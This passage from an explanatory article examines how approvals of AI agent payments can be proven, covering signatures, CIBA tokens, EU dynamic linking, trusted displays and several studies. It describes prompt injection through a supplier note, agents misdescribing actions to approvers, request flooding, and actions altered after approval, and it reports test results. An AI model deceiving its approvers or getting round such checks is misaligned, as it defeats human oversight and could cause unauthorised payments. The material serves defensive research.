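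In Norden's case, the task might be "prepare November's invoices for review, pay nothing". The agent would have to send the signed limits with its payment request, and the bank would refuse to pay. If the payment went through anyway, an investigator could use the reference number to find Ruiz's instruction, the agent's request and the bank's decision. Luitel acknowledges that AP2 already provides some of this evidence, but says AP2 doesn't settle who bears a loss or how long companies must keep their records.

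On July 21, 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which addresses part of the problem. According to Luitel, the bill covers "custodial user agents", which act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and generally requires them to keep real-time records of their actions. It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop technical standards for verifying that a user authorized an agent and for keeping records that others can audit.

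The bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service. The duty to keep records would add little by itself, because the Norden line is already a record that an agent made in real time. The standards could matter more if they required something the agent can't write, such as Ruiz's signature.

NIST has its own project on agent identity and permissions, but its draft plan from February 2026 starts with agents operating inside organizations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. A payment agent acts across organizations whenever it sends an order to a bank.

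### Borrowed phones and pressured approvers

A valid signature shows that someone used Ruiz's key. A colleague who knows the PIN to Ruiz's phone can produce a signature that passes every check. Schrock explicitly leaves identifying the person behind a key to whoever runs the directory.

Suppose a valid signature accompanies 99% of the payments that Ruiz approves and 0.1% of those that Ruiz doesn't, because somebody borrowed the phone. The likelihood ratio is then 990. By Bayes' rule, a bank that is at even odds after Ruiz's denial should become about 99.9% confident that Ruiz approved the payment. If the second figure is 1% instead, the ratio is 99 and the bank should be 99% confident. Both ratios are far higher than the 3 assumed earlier for the agent's log line. The chance of guessing a signature is too small to affect the result, so nearly all the remaining doubt comes from people, phones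 and the directory.

A signature is also no evidence that Ruiz signed willingly. A manager might stand over Ruiz and demand approval, or threaten Ruiz's job. Schrock accepts that the procedure can't prevent coercion or stop two approvers from conspiring. A company can require several people to sign the same order, so that a thief or bully at least has to reach more than one of them. The receipts would also name everyone who signed, which might deter some of them.

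An approver may also sign without reading. Schrock tells organizations to reserve signed approvals for rare, high-risk actions and to use automatic limits for the rest. The receipts can help expose careless approval because each includes the times of the request and the signature. In Schrock's example, the approver took 3 minutes and 35 seconds. If Ruiz's receipts showed dozens of approvals, each signed within two seconds of the request, an auditor could conclude that they weren't read properly, as with Stephan's 400 documents a day. Schrock also suggests tracking how often approvers refuse and running drills, with their agreement, in which what the screen shows doesn't match the order.

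### Approved steps that add up to something forbidden

Even a careful approver with a secure phone can approve each step and still get a result they had forbidden. Suppose a company forbids paying any supplier more than €10,000 a month without the director's consent. Ruiz signs three payments of €4,800 to Norden over three weeks. Each receipt is valid, but together the payments come to €14,400, which the director never approved. A bank could catch this by keeping a running total, but other combinations are harder to detect.

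*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the request is forbidden because of what the agent copied into the file several steps earlier. If the user signed the request, Schrock's procedure would still produce a valid receipt.

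Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen that connects the steps. A trusted program records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks which data each file came from. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and the combined effect. In this case, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that statement.

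The researchers tested it on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 using each of four screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. The ratio in this table is the approval rate for legitimate requests divided by the rate for forbidden ones:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
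| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 23 seconds |
| The details, the restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.6 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect of the facts is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that it reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. But the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no benefit. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

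Even with the best screen, people were only 3.6 times as likely to approve a request that respected the user's restriction as one that violated it. By Bayes' rule, their approval was therefore weak evidence that the user had allowed the action, even if a signature could prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had approved it. Half of the requests in the study were malicious, which is unlikely in ordinary work, and people who rarely see a bad request may pay less attention than these volunteers did.

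The program behind the screen did better when it could block actions itself. Hossain and colleagues ran two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on tasks containing malicious instructions. When every request was approved automatically, Llama carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs and Qwen in 58. When the program blocked anything it judged forbidden or couldn't assess, these numbers fell to 6 and 7. Completed runs on harmless tasks also fell, from 104 to 100 for Llama and from 110 to 106 for Qwen.

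These results depend on complete records. In a separate test on 80 forbidden actions that could be recognized only from earlier steps, the program detected 69. It detected 51 when some of the records were missing, and only 16 when it couldn't keep track of what had already happened. With records missing, blocking everything uncertain reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%. A company whose agents use many outside services may struggle to collect complete records.

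A company could combine this program with Schrock's receipts by adding the statement of the combined effect to the order Ruiz signs. For the third Norden payment, the order might include the line "This brings November's payments to Norden to €14,400; the limit without the director's consent is €10,000." An auditor could then prove that the warning was part of what Ruiz signed. The company would need to keep the agent from writing that line, and the bank would have to trust the program that writes it.

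## Approvals given on a separate device

Ruiz can answer an approval request without owning a signing key or sending the answer through the agent. Many companies already use an identity provider, a service that checks who employees are when they log in. That service can send the request to Ruiz's phone, collect the answer and issue a record of it. This out-of-band confirmation makes it much harder for an agent to invent Ruiz's approval, but it doesn't guarantee that the phone displayed the payment details correctly.

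### From the agent's request to the token

One standard for such requests is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, had in mind cases such as a bank teller who needs to identify a customer, or a shopper who approves a payment at a till by phone. Most web logins send a person's browser to the identity provider and back again. In CIBA, the program that needs the answer contacts the provider directly, so the person can be away from the computer. For the Norden payment, the messages would be:

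1. The company's payment software, acting for the agent, proves its own identity to the provider and asks for Ruiz's approval. It identifies Ruiz in exactly one way, such as by an email address. It may add a short message for Ruiz and suggest a time limit.
2. The provider checks the request and replies at once with a reference number too long to guess, and the number of seconds until the request expires. The standard's example allows 120.
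3. The provider prompts Ruiz's phone. Ruiz logs in there and accepts or refuses.
4. Meanwhile the payment software keeps asking the provider for the result, by default no more than once every five seconds. Until Ruiz answers, the reply is "authorization_pending". In other versions, the provider notifies the software when there is an answer, or sends the result directly.
5. If Ruiz accepts, the provider issues tokens and the reference number stops working. If Ruiz refuses, the software receives "access_denied". If time runs out, it receives "expired_token".

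If Ruiz is at lunch, the agent gets an error and no token. Some coding tools instead accepted whichever answer happened to be selected when the timer ran out.

The provider issues at least two tokens. The software presents the access token to whoever carries out the action, here the bank. The provider signs the ID token, which names the provider, the person who logged in, and the program that made the request, and gives the time. Anyone with the provider's public key can check it without trusting the agent. The standard's sample ID tokens contain no amount or payee, so a token like these would show that Ruiz logged in at 14:02 and agreed to something, but not which payment Ruiz approved.

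Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization* describes a version for AI agents that can fill this gap. The agent's software attaches structured details of the action, and the phone displays them, as in "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp". According to Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA*, the approved details come back with the access token, so the record can include the sum and the supplier. Auth0 also asks for approval every time, regardless of earlier permissions, so an approval given in October can't be reused for a request in November.

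The details are optional, though, and Auth0 checks only that their type, such as a payment, is permitted. The service receiving the token has to compare the details with the actual order. If the bank skips this comparison, the agent could present a token for €480 with an order for €4,800, and CIBA would not prevent it.

Auth0 normally sends approval requests to its own phone app, but customers can choose email instead, which the company warns is more vulnerable to phishing. An agent that manages Ruiz's inbox could open the link in such an email, and only the login that follows would stop it from answering the request.

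A CIBA token is far better evidence than the agent's log line, because the provider that issues it doesn't need the approval to finish a task. But relying on the token still means trusting the provider. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the user signs nothing in this procedure, and that anyone who holds the access token can use it. The company also pays the provider and probably has a say in which phone counts as Ruiz's, so a bank in a dispute with the company would want to know how that phone was registered.

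### A security key for large transfers

Biometric Update's *AI agent identity and next‑gen enterprise authentication prominent at RSAC 2026* reports that IBM, Auth0 and Yubico presented a design in March 2026 that adds a physical key to CIBA. They presented it at the RSA Conference, a security industry event where several vendors showed ways to identify agents.

Yubico and Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting describe the design in a joint statement. When one of IBM's watsonx agents proposes an action, a "consent engine" applies the company's policy to decide whether a person must approve it, and routine actions go ahead without approval. They recommend human approval for actions such as transfers above a set amount, transactions with new partners, access to highly sensitive documents and the release of code to critical systems. If approval is needed, Auth0 sends the decision-maker a CIBA request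 that describes the action, such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, that person must also tap a YubiKey, a small device that holds a private key.

The companies want approval to be "enforced cryptographically, not simply recorded in logs after the fact". This is a sound principle, because an approval is much harder to invent when the payment can't proceed without the tap. They also say the tap proves the approver was physically present, can't be replayed or manipulated remotely, and ties the approval to a verified identity. They call the result non-repudiation, meaning proof that the approver can't credibly deny later.

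The claim that a person was present is the most convincing, since neither an agent nor a remote hacker can touch the key. But a colleague can, so the link to Ruiz depends on who has the key and whether it also requires a PIN. The companies don't specify whether the YubiKey signs the details of the transfer or only logs the approver in. If it only logs Ruiz in, anyone checking the record still has to trust Auth0 for the amount. The statement promotes all three companies' products and doesn't report any tests.

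### The EU rule on amount and payee

European banks have worked under a more precise rule for years. When a customer pays online, the bank must normally ask for two kinds of proof out of three: something the customer knows, something they have, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. Together these produce an authentication code. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" between the code and the payment:

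- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The bank must not accept a code more than once. It must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen from tampering at every stage.

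Like a signed approval, the code therefore won't work if an agent changes the amount afterwards or tries to reuse it. But the rule doesn't cover invoice numbers, so Ruiz could still approve paying Norden the right amount for the wrong invoice.

If Ruiz approves several payments together, the code has to be specific only to the total and the payees. As worded, the rule would allow the same code if the amounts for Norden (€4,800) and another supplier (€480) were swapped, because the total and the payees would stay the same. A company that wants each approval record to prove a single payment would have to ask its bank for more than the rule requires.

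Even a single payee can be difficult to handle on a separate device. A question submitted to the EBA concerns hardware tokens that have only number keys. These tokens can't calculate a code from a full international account number because it contains letters.

The Norden payment may not need a code. The European Commission lets banks skip this authentication for payments to payees on a list the customer approved earlier, for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, and for payments through some systems reserved for businesses. A bank may still ask for the code, and would have good reason to if it expects agents to send orders.

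The EU is replacing the directive that the rule is based on. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on the new payment laws by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026. Parliament still has to vote, so nothing has changed yet.

Dynamic linking works well partly because the bank is responsible for the display and already has the payment order. In CIBA, however, the program requesting the approval supplies the text shown on the phone.

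### What you see is what you sign

Fernandez and colleagues designed CIBA to show little explanation on the phone. A request can include a message, which should be short and preferably contain a random code such as "W4SCT". The same code appears on both devices, so a customer at a bank counter can see that the phone and the teller's screen refer to the same transaction. The program that makes the request chooses the wording.

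Auth0's structured details also come from the agent's side. Ruiz sees what the bank will receive if ordinary software copies them from the payment order, but if the model writes them, Ruiz is approving the agent's own description of its request. A bank that compares the details with the order will catch a false amount, but it can't check a phrase such as "already confirmed by the warehouse", which may persuade Ruiz to approve.

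Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, borrows a remedy from digital signatures. Engineers have long required that "what you see is what you sign", because someone who controls the screen can show one document while the signer's key signs another. Banks and makers of hardware wallets, devices that store cryptocurrency keys, address this problem with a trusted display, on which software the attacker can't control shows the actual transaction.

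Weng calls the equivalent for AI agents Consent Integrity. It has four conditions:

1. Trusted software describes the action to the overseer from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as data leaving the machine or files that nobody could recover, even if the action disguises them.
3. The agent can't write on, cover or answer the screen.
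4. Only the action described can run under the approval.

The fourth condition is binding, which a digest can provide. The screen can still include the agent's explanation, but labeled as untrusted.

The first two conditions are harder to meet for agents than for wallets. A wallet transaction is a fixed piece of data with a clear meaning, but an agent may ask to run a command whose effect depends on a script, which may fetch another program. Software that describes the action must first work out what the command will do.

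A single payment order is closer to the wallet case because it has only a few fields, which ordinary software can display as "Pay €4,800 to Norden Supplies, invoice 2217" with the account number underneath. The difficulty would return if the agent asked Ruiz to approve a script that pays all of November's invoices.

### Actions the software cannot interpret

No program can work out the effect of every possible action, so Weng requires only that the display include every relevant fact the software can reliably extract. If the software can't classify an action, it must mark the action as uninspectable or high-risk and ask the overseer, rather than let it through as if it were safe.

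The approval record should include this label too. Suppose Ruiz approves the November script after reading "This program could not be inspected". An entry that reads only "Payment of €4,800 to Norden Supplies approved by M. Ruiz" would imply that Ruiz had seen the supplier and the sum. The entry should record that Ruiz allowed the script to run without knowing what it would pay.

Weng built the part that analyzes actions, describes them and ties each approval to one action. The prototype doesn't include a screen that the agent can't reach or a barrier that forces every action through the software, both of which Weng assumes are in place.

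Two public catalogs, neither of them compiled for the purpose, served as tests. One lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and the other lists everyday commands. The shares below follow from Weng's counts:

| What the software did | 1,330 examples of misuse | 28,798 everyday examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stated a specific danger | 30% | about 9% |
| Marked the command uninspectable | 60% | 87% |
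| Let it through without asking | 10% | 4% |

The software prompted for 90% of the misuses and 96% of the everyday commands, so a prompt alone is not evidence of danger. A specific warning is more useful because it was over three times as common among the misuses. But the "uninspectable" label was more common on harmless commands, and someone who sees it all day will probably stop taking it seriously.

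Weng traces the problem to the list of programs the software trusts. Nearly all the "uninspectable" labels on everyday commands arose because the program wasn't on the list, and every misuse that got through used a listed program. A longer list would reduce prompts but let more misuse through. A company whose agent uses only a few tools could manage with a shorter list than these catalogs require, and one whose agent only submits payment orders might not need to interpret commands at all.

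The prototype missed none of a smaller set of 22 malicious cases. It explained 17 and marked five as uninspectable. Weng wrote both the cases and the software, and warns readers not to rely on this result. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on Weng's own cases while letting common misuses through. Nobody tested whether people understood the descriptions.

### Ten agent runtimes

The industry often calls a human approval a second factor, like the code a bank sends to a customer's phone after they enter a password. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval is a second factor only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce it and it applies to exactly the action that runs.

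They then examined ten agent runtimes (software on which developers build agents), including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google's ADK and CrewAI. They tested nine and studied the published code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They excluded Claude Code, Codex and Cursor because their code is proprietary.

Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the runtimes produced an approval record that a third party could verify, though they based this on reading the runtimes' interfaces, not on an experiment. The runtimes mostly stored approvals as an unsigned "true" or a similar mark in the run's saved state. This agrees with what Dai and colleagues found in a different set of frameworks.

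The researchers could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. In three, including the one in the OpenAI Agents SDK, the action that ran was always the one approved. A fourth prevented some changes after approval but not all. In the other four, the action could change after approval. If Ruiz's company had built its agent on one of those four, a payment could be marked "approved" even though Ruiz had never seen it.

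These results describe the runtimes without any changes by developers. A careful developer could close several of the gaps, for instance by giving each approval a single-use number and showing the overseer the action's real details. But a bank cannot tell from the record whether the developer has done this.

The researchers also tested payment protocols and approval designs. None of their attacks on binding succeeded against AP2's signed mandates, but two different payees could look the same on its sample approval screen. They found more weaknesses in what the screen showed than in what the key signed.

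### Fifteen models reading two versions of a request

Kodathala and colleagues tested a trusted display by building a gateway, a program on a separate computer that every important action must pass through. When the agent proposes an action, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only a reference number. The user's phone shows a description built from the stored action, and the user approves the action by signing with a key on the phone. The gateway then runs the stored action, whatever the agent sends next.

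No people took part in the tests. In one set of tests, 15 language models from nine companies acted as approvers, much as a classifier already does in Claude Code. Each model judged 23 malicious requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. It saw each request both as the agent described it and as the trusted display showed it, with and without the agent's explanation.

| What the models read | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Harmless rate ÷ malicious rate |
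|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 70% | 100% | 1.4 |
| The trusted display | 2% | 84% | 42 |

If a relying party initially considers a request equally likely to be legitimate or malicious, Bayes' rule implies that a model's approval should raise its confidence that the request is legitimate to about 59% if the model read the agent's description, and to about 98% if it read the trusted display. Every model did better with the display. The weakest model caught 13% of the malicious requests from the description, while every model caught at least 90% from the display.

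In one example, the agent's description matched what the user wanted but left something out. All 15 models approved the action based on this description, but refused it when the trusted display showed the missing part.

Descriptions scored low partly because the test gave some malicious and harmless requests identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart. This represents the problem fairly, because an approver who sees only the description can't detect a skillful lie, but real agents may lie less skillfully or not at all.

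The models also refused 16% of harmless requests. The researchers had used placeholders such as "<report placeholder>" instead of real documents, and these appeared on the display but not in the agent's description. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models mentioned the placeholder, and they often reasonably objected that the user had asked to send a report. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. If the models had also approved every malicious request that they refused while mentioning a placeholder, they would still have caught 92% of malicious requests.

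The display performed worst, at 88%, when a false detail was plausible. That would worry a company whose agent had a slightly wrong amount for Norden. A trusted display shows the amount faithfully, but the approver needs to know what it should be. The models in the test had an accurate statement of the user's task. If the statement comes from a conversation in which the agent wrote a message for the user, as Dwyer's did, the display and that statement could match and both be wrong.

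People may do much worse. For Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, the same ratio was only 3.6 with the best screen, though many of the requests they saw were harder to judge because the harm came from earlier steps.

Kodathala and colleagues also ran tests with simple programs in place of people, using 609 combinations of a user's task and a malicious request. When the agent lied about its action, a simulated approver that compared the screen with the task let through 54% of the attacks if the agent had written the text on the screen, and 3% if the display was trusted. A simulated approver that believed the agent's words did no better with a trusted display that included the agent's explanation, letting through 54%. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%.

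Removing the explanation made almost no difference for the language models. Ruiz might resemble either kind of approver after a long afternoon of invoices, so leaving the explanation off the screen seems safer.

### What the second device adds

In these tests, using a phone for out-of-band confirmation added no measurable protection. Kodathala and colleagues compared their gateway with a trusted display on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The results were the same in 137 of 140 comparisons on scripted attacks and in all of the tests on the 609 combinations.

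The three exceptions arose because only the phone version offered to "allow similar" actions in future, not because of the device itself. This option helped the simulated approver that read the screen imperfectly by giving it fewer chances to make a mistake. But with the careless approver, the attack's success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one thoughtless approval also covered later actions.

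But the tests were unlikely to show an advantage for the phone, because the attacker always controlled the agent and never the computer's screen. If an attacker takes over the whole computer, its display can no longer be trusted, but the phone may still be trustworthy. The researchers acknowledge this. The EU payment rule takes a middle position, letting banks use a single phone for everything if they isolate the sensitive software and check that nobody has altered it.

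For a relying party such as the bank, the signature is the more important difference. A click on a trusted screen may protect the company at 14:02, but the bank still has only the company's statement that Ruiz clicked. A company worried only about its agent's mistakes could reasonably start with a good display on the same machine and add the phone for payments that outsiders may question.

### Floods of requests

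A trusted display shows each request accurately, but an agent can still flood the overseer with requests until they accept one, either through inattention or to stop the notifications.

Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on floods of approval requests in any of the seven runtimes where they could measure this. In five of them, the model raised 20 pending requests in a single turn. Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and six actions a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. Against a simulated human, floods always succeeded without these limits and succeeded 45 to 60% of the time with them.

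The exact figures depend on how inattentive the researchers made the simulated person, but the same arithmetic applies generally. Suppose Ruiz is careful and wrongly accepts only 5% of false requests. If each answer is independent, the chance that he accepts at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With three requests, it is about 14%. Limiting the number of requests therefore helps a lot but doesn't solve the problem. Even the 5% rate is optimistic, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command the first time they saw one.

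To prevent unwanted prompts, a CIBA provider can require a code that only the user knows. The program must ask the user for the code each time before a prompt reaches the phone, and Fernandez and colleagues forbid programs to store it. This works well in a call center, where the customer is on the line. It works poorly for an agent running overnight, because Ruiz would have to be at the computer to enter the code before each prompt, and the agent might see it as Ruiz typed.

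Another option is to ask for approval less often. In a further simulation, Kodathala and colleagues assumed that each prompt makes the next careless approval more likely. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Under that last policy, most successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the three policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so we can't tell from these results how often a real company should ask.

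The record should also include refusals, for the same reason. "Approved by M. Ruiz, 14:02" means much less if Ruiz had refused the same payment at 13:58, 13:59 and 14:01. The identity provider or gateway can see those refusals even when the bank sees only the successful request, and it could report the number of earlier requests with the approval.

### A key that signed and a person who saw

Tests can cover only the attacks that someone thought of. Kodathala and colleagues therefore also used Tamarin, a program that checks mathematically whether a protocol has a given property. In their model, the agent is an attacker that can choose any action and explanation, read everything the gateway sends back and send it any message. The proofs cover an unlimited number of sessions. The researchers checked 53 statements about their design and several weaker designs. Every result matched their expectations,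 including for the statements they expected to be false.

These are the main results, applied to Ruiz:

| What Tamarin proved | What has to be true for the proof to hold |
|---|---|
| The gateway runs an action at most once for each approval | None of the assumptions below |
| Ruiz's device signed exactly this action | Nobody else could register the first key in Ruiz's name |
| Ruiz approved exactly this action | The same, and the page on the phone showed the action that the key was signing, and Ruiz decided from the trusted part of the screen, not from the agent's explanation |

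When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found a way for the proof to fail. The model also assumes that the underlying cryptography is sound.

The second and third rows of the table describe different kinds of proof. A judge with Ruiz's public key can confirm that the key signed the Norden order, even if the page on the phone showed something different. To conclude that Ruiz saw €4,800 and agreed to it, the judge also has to assume that the page was accurate, because the part of the phone that signs doesn't display what it is signing. The signature can't prove that the page was accurate, or that Ruiz read it, which a tired person might not do.

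The distinction matters most when Ruiz and the company are in a dispute. If the company runs the gateway, it also runs the page, and it could in principle have shown Ruiz one order while the phone signed another. An auditor would then need evidence about the page, such as a copy of the software in use that day and a record of who could change it. If a bank serves the page from the order it has received, the company no longer controls the page, though Ruiz then has to trust the bank. The EU rule already requires roughly this arrangement for payments.

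A careful record would keep the two claims apart:

> On 3 November at 14:02, M. Ruiz's key signed the order to pay €4,800 to Norden Supplies for invoice 2217. The bank's software produced the text shown on the phone. There were no earlier requests for this payment.

The bank can verify the first sentence from the signature. The other two depend on the bank's own records, which Ruiz's lawyer could ask to inspect.
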